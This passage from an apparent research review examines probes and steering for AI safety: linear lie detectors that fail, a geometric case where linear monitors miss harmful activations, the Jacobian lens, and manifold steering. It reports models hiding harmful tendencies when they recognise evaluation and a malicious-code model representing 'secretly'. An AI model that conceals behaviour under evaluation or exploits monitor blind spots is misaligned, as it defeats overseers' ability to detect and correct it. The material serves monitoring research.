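Probes for lying have a much weaker record. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception, which differ mainly in their training data. The test set contained 8,916 answers that three language models gave either as an ordinary assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers followed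 the same role-play instruction.

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth, not truth itself. In one test, they told the model to answer in square brackets and asked for 7 + 6. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would classify the wrong answer as true. Two other tests separated truth from an answer's likelihood in context and from a fictional character's beliefs. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and had the best overall results, so at least some of the earlier failures came from the training data rather than from the linear boundary.

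In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), the researchers compared boundaries of different shapes directly, using the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. One probe was an ordinary linear one. Another first projected the activation onto a plane with one direction for truth and one for whether the sentence is negated. A third used the quadratic function

$$f(h) = w^\top h + h^\top W h + b .$$

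They trained these probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. The table gives the AUC at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The last column shows results for a new linear probe trained on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had just deceived the user.

| Kind of lie | Linear | Plane | Quadratic | Trained on the same kind |
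|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about itself in a game | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer on a dangerous topic | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous task | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe usually performed worse than the linear one. A more flexible boundary can fit the training lies more closely, but this adds no information about other kinds of lies.

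The 0.13 in the last row is much worse than guessing. The linear probe scored lies as *more* honest than truthful answers 87% of the time, so reversing its scores would have made it a fairly good detector. Its direction separates the two groups but does not represent honesty in this test. Perhaps the probe gave high honesty scores to answers that declined to help with something dangerous. Moustafa and colleagues did not test this explanation, but von Klinski and colleagues found a similar confusion.

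In each test set, a straight boundary separates lies from honest answers well, but no single boundary works for all of them. The region account would predict this if different kinds of lie occupy regions with their own local directions. But the same result would follow if "deception" were one name for several unrelated features. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that a less flexible probe, restricted to a few directions that separate harmful from harmless personas, generalised better across ten datasets than probes on the raw activations.

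### What a straight boundary can miss

Better data can't rescue a linear monitor if the property has no straight boundary. Suppose that harmless activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an equal number of harmful ones lie around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. The best straight boundary just touches the inner circle, for example the line $x=1$. All the harmless points are then on one side. A harmful point at angle $\theta$ has $x = 2\cos\theta$, which is greater than 1 only within 60 degrees of the $x$-axis, or for one third of the circle. The monitor's accuracy is therefore

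$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac23 .$$

Moving the line inwards would catch more harmful points but also mislabel more harmless ones. A test on magnitude, such as $x^2+y^2 > 2.25$, labels every point correctly.

The two-thirds figure makes the linear monitor sound better than it is. It raises no false alarms, but it misses two thirds of the harmful activations. Its AUC is only 0.5, because both circles are symmetrical about the same centre.

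Non-linear monitors can solve this problem with little extra computation. The quadratic function above does so with $w=0$, $b=-2.25$ and the identity matrix for $W$. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) extends linear probes in this way, adding higher-order terms when there is enough compute or an input is difficult. Another option is a polytope probe, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) defines for harmfulness and dishonesty. It uses several boundaries, 16 in the main version, and an activation counts as harmless only if it is on the right side of all of them. Four straight boundaries are enough to separate the two circles. If they form a square whose sides are 1.2 from the centre, its corners are about 1.7 from the centre, so the inner circle fits inside the square and the outer circle lies entirely outside.

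Nobody has shown that a safety-relevant feature of a language model looks like this. Onion codes, which need a test on magnitude, are known only from small recurrent networks, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that an activation's length carries almost no information about truthfulness or toxicity. A later layer might also convert a difference in magnitude into a difference in direction, which a linear probe could detect. Still, the example is a good reason to train a simple non-linear probe alongside a linear one. If both use the same training data and combine tokens in the same way, much better performance from the non-linear probe on new data would suggest that a linear boundary misses some of the relevant information.

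### The Jacobian lens

A probe can only detect a property that someone thought to label. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and others at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), needs no labels. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

To build the lens for layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation at one token changes the final activation at that token and every later one. These effects form a Jacobian matrix, which they average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

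$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

They then apply this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers, followed by the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix, and the result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

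In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens when the model apparently recognised that it was being evaluated. Suppressing these representations could bring out harmful tendencies the model had otherwise concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The suppression experiment matters more than the lens readings alone because it shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour.

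The lens is linear apart from its final normalisation and softmax, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) helps to explain why such a simple tool works. If activations have a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathrm{Cov}(h_{\text{final}}, h_\ell)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_\ell)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary least squares matrix for predicting the final activation from the earlier one. So in this idealised case, the average Jacobian is also the best linear read-out. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the paper describes the resulting errors.

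Even the best linear read-out can miss a non-linear code. If later layers responded only to $x^2+y^2$ in the two-circle example, the effect of a small change would be $(2x, 2y)$. This averages to zero around each circle, so the lens would show nothing. The lens also identifies only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the network. Mackey and colleagues showed that its readings also depend partly on how the network behaves off-manifold. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, calls the lens useful but limited and suggests using it to generate hypotheses during audits. That seems right, since a word's appearance in the lens is a reason to run an intervention, but its absence is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

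### Steering along a fitted curve

The manifold account makes a stronger practical claim about control than about monitoring. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* argues that steering a concept that doesn't lie on a straight line requires following the concept's shape. The main evidence is the weekday experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, part of a larger study.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B sums with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token. They reduced these activations to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer, which gave seven averages for weekdays. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces, that passes exactly through the averages.

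They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To measure the distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p - \sqrt q\big\| ,$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that don't overlap at all. The outputs also form a ring in calendar order, because the model gives a little probability to the days next to its answer.

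Wurgaft and colleagues then asked whether moving along one curve corresponds to moving along the other. The table shows three comparisons.

| Task | Correlation with output distance: curve | Straight line | Unnaturalness under steering: curve | Straight line | Fit in the reverse test: optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
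| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The first pair of columns shows how well distances between activations match distances along the output curve. Distance along the activation curve matches much better than straight-line distance.

For the second pair, the researchers steered from one value to another and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. With straight paths, the outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far on average. The jumps seen with weekdays also occurred in the other tasks, and near the midpoint, the model sometimes gave unrelated tokens more probability than any single day or month.

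In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and nothing required it to leave that line, but it ended much closer to the activation curve. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

They also tested control of two properties at once. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed Llama a 2,048-word random walk across it. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one of the surface's coordinates changed the column the model predicted but left the row almost unchanged. People would want this kind of independent control for safety, for example to make a model more cautious without making it less honest.

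### Would straight pieces do as well?

The correlations are weaker evidence for a curve than they seem. Suppose the seven days were seven perpendicular directions, as one version of the linear account holds. A path through them in calendar order would still get longer by the same amount with each day, and so would a path through the seven outputs. The lengths of the two paths would correlate almost perfectly, even though the model represented nothing between the days. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order themselves.

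The lower correlations for straight lines don't favour a simple ring either. On a perfect circle, straight-line distance and distance along the circle have a correlation of about 0.98. For weekdays the correlation was 0.89, so the seven averages probably spread over more dimensions than a flat ring does. In the extreme case, the seven averages would lie in perpendicular directions, with the same straight-line distance between every pair of days.

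Steering provides causal evidence, but the straight and curved paths differed in more than shape. Steering along the straight path replaced the whole activation with a blend of averages, while steering along the curved path replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the damage from straight-path steering may therefore have come from erasing information about the prompt.

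The other weakness is that the curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path does not. A fairer comparison would join the same averages with straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and Wednesday to Thursday. On a regular ring, this path stays close to the arc, so it would presumably make Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer, as the curve did. For ages, with 91 averages one year apart, the spline and the straight segments would be almost the same path.

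Wurgaft and colleagues don't report this baseline. Their experiment is good evidence that steering works better when it stays near natural activations, but it doesn't show that the path has to be curved. The region account would also predict that a path through the regions for Tuesday and Wednesday produces those answers. The reverse test doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because an activation that makes the model answer "Tuesday" is likely to be near the average for Tuesday. Supporters of the manifold account could fairly reply that short straight pieces only approximate their curve, but the difference hardly matters to someone who only wants better control.

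### When steering vectors are unreliable

Most steering in practice concerns traits of an assistant, such as how agreeable it is, and these have no obvious sequence of values to follow. The usual method takes pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations:

$$v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

Adding $v$ to the activations then changes the behaviour on average, but on some inputs it has no effect or the opposite effect.

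Braun looked for geometric signs of this problem in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences $h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along $v$. Researchers can measure both properties before steering the model, so they are useful warning signs.

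Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The two circles are an extreme example: if each harmless point is paired with the harmful point at the same angle, every difference points outwards, so the differences cancel and $v=0$. But differences would also disagree if a dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own straight direction, or if the model had no consistent representation of the behaviour. Braun's measures can therefore show that one vector is inadequate, but not which geometry should replace it.

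Braun also made steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. This makes it hard to speak of a single direction for a behaviour. It also means that we can't infer exactly where the model stores the behaviour from a steering vector's success.

### Refusal, sycophancy and other open cases

Researchers have tested linear read-outs on many features that matter for safety, including harmful requests, several kinds of lying, sycophancy, and a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. They have used straight steering vectors on truthfulness, refusal and several personality traits. They have tested curved steering on weekdays, months, letters, ages, positions on artificial grids and the position of a simulated car. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested.

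Extending the method to those features requires more than new prompts. To fit the curve, researchers need to know the concept's values and how they relate to each other. Nobody has such a list for sycophancy, which may vary in kind as well as strength. The weekday method also measures the effect on only the next token, while sycophancy or persuasion shows up over a whole answer.

For monitoring, there is strong evidence that linear tools, which need little compute, are good enough to flag harmful requests when a more compute-intensive classifier can check the result. The evidence that they are good enough to detect lies is much weaker. Even for lies, though, the results so far favour improving the training data over using a more complicated boundary.

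Precise steering plausibly needs curved geometry when the goal is to reach intermediate values of an ordered property. This is unproven for the features that safety researchers most want to control. If the aim is only to switch a model from one state to another, the path between them may not matter, since both of Wurgaft and colleagues' methods end at the average for the target value.

On a more pragmatic view, performance on held-out tasks matters more than the geometric account. The work on lie detectors supports this, because von Klinski and colleagues improved on eight linear probes with another linear probe. But a held-out test can reveal failures only on the kinds of input it includes. A probe can do well on new short prompts and then miss 99% of attacks in long ones, or detect one kind of lie and give reversed results on another. Geometry can help testers choose better tests. If a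 monitor reads only direction, they should look for harmful and harmless activations that differ in magnitude. If it relies on one direction across many situations, they should test each situation separately.
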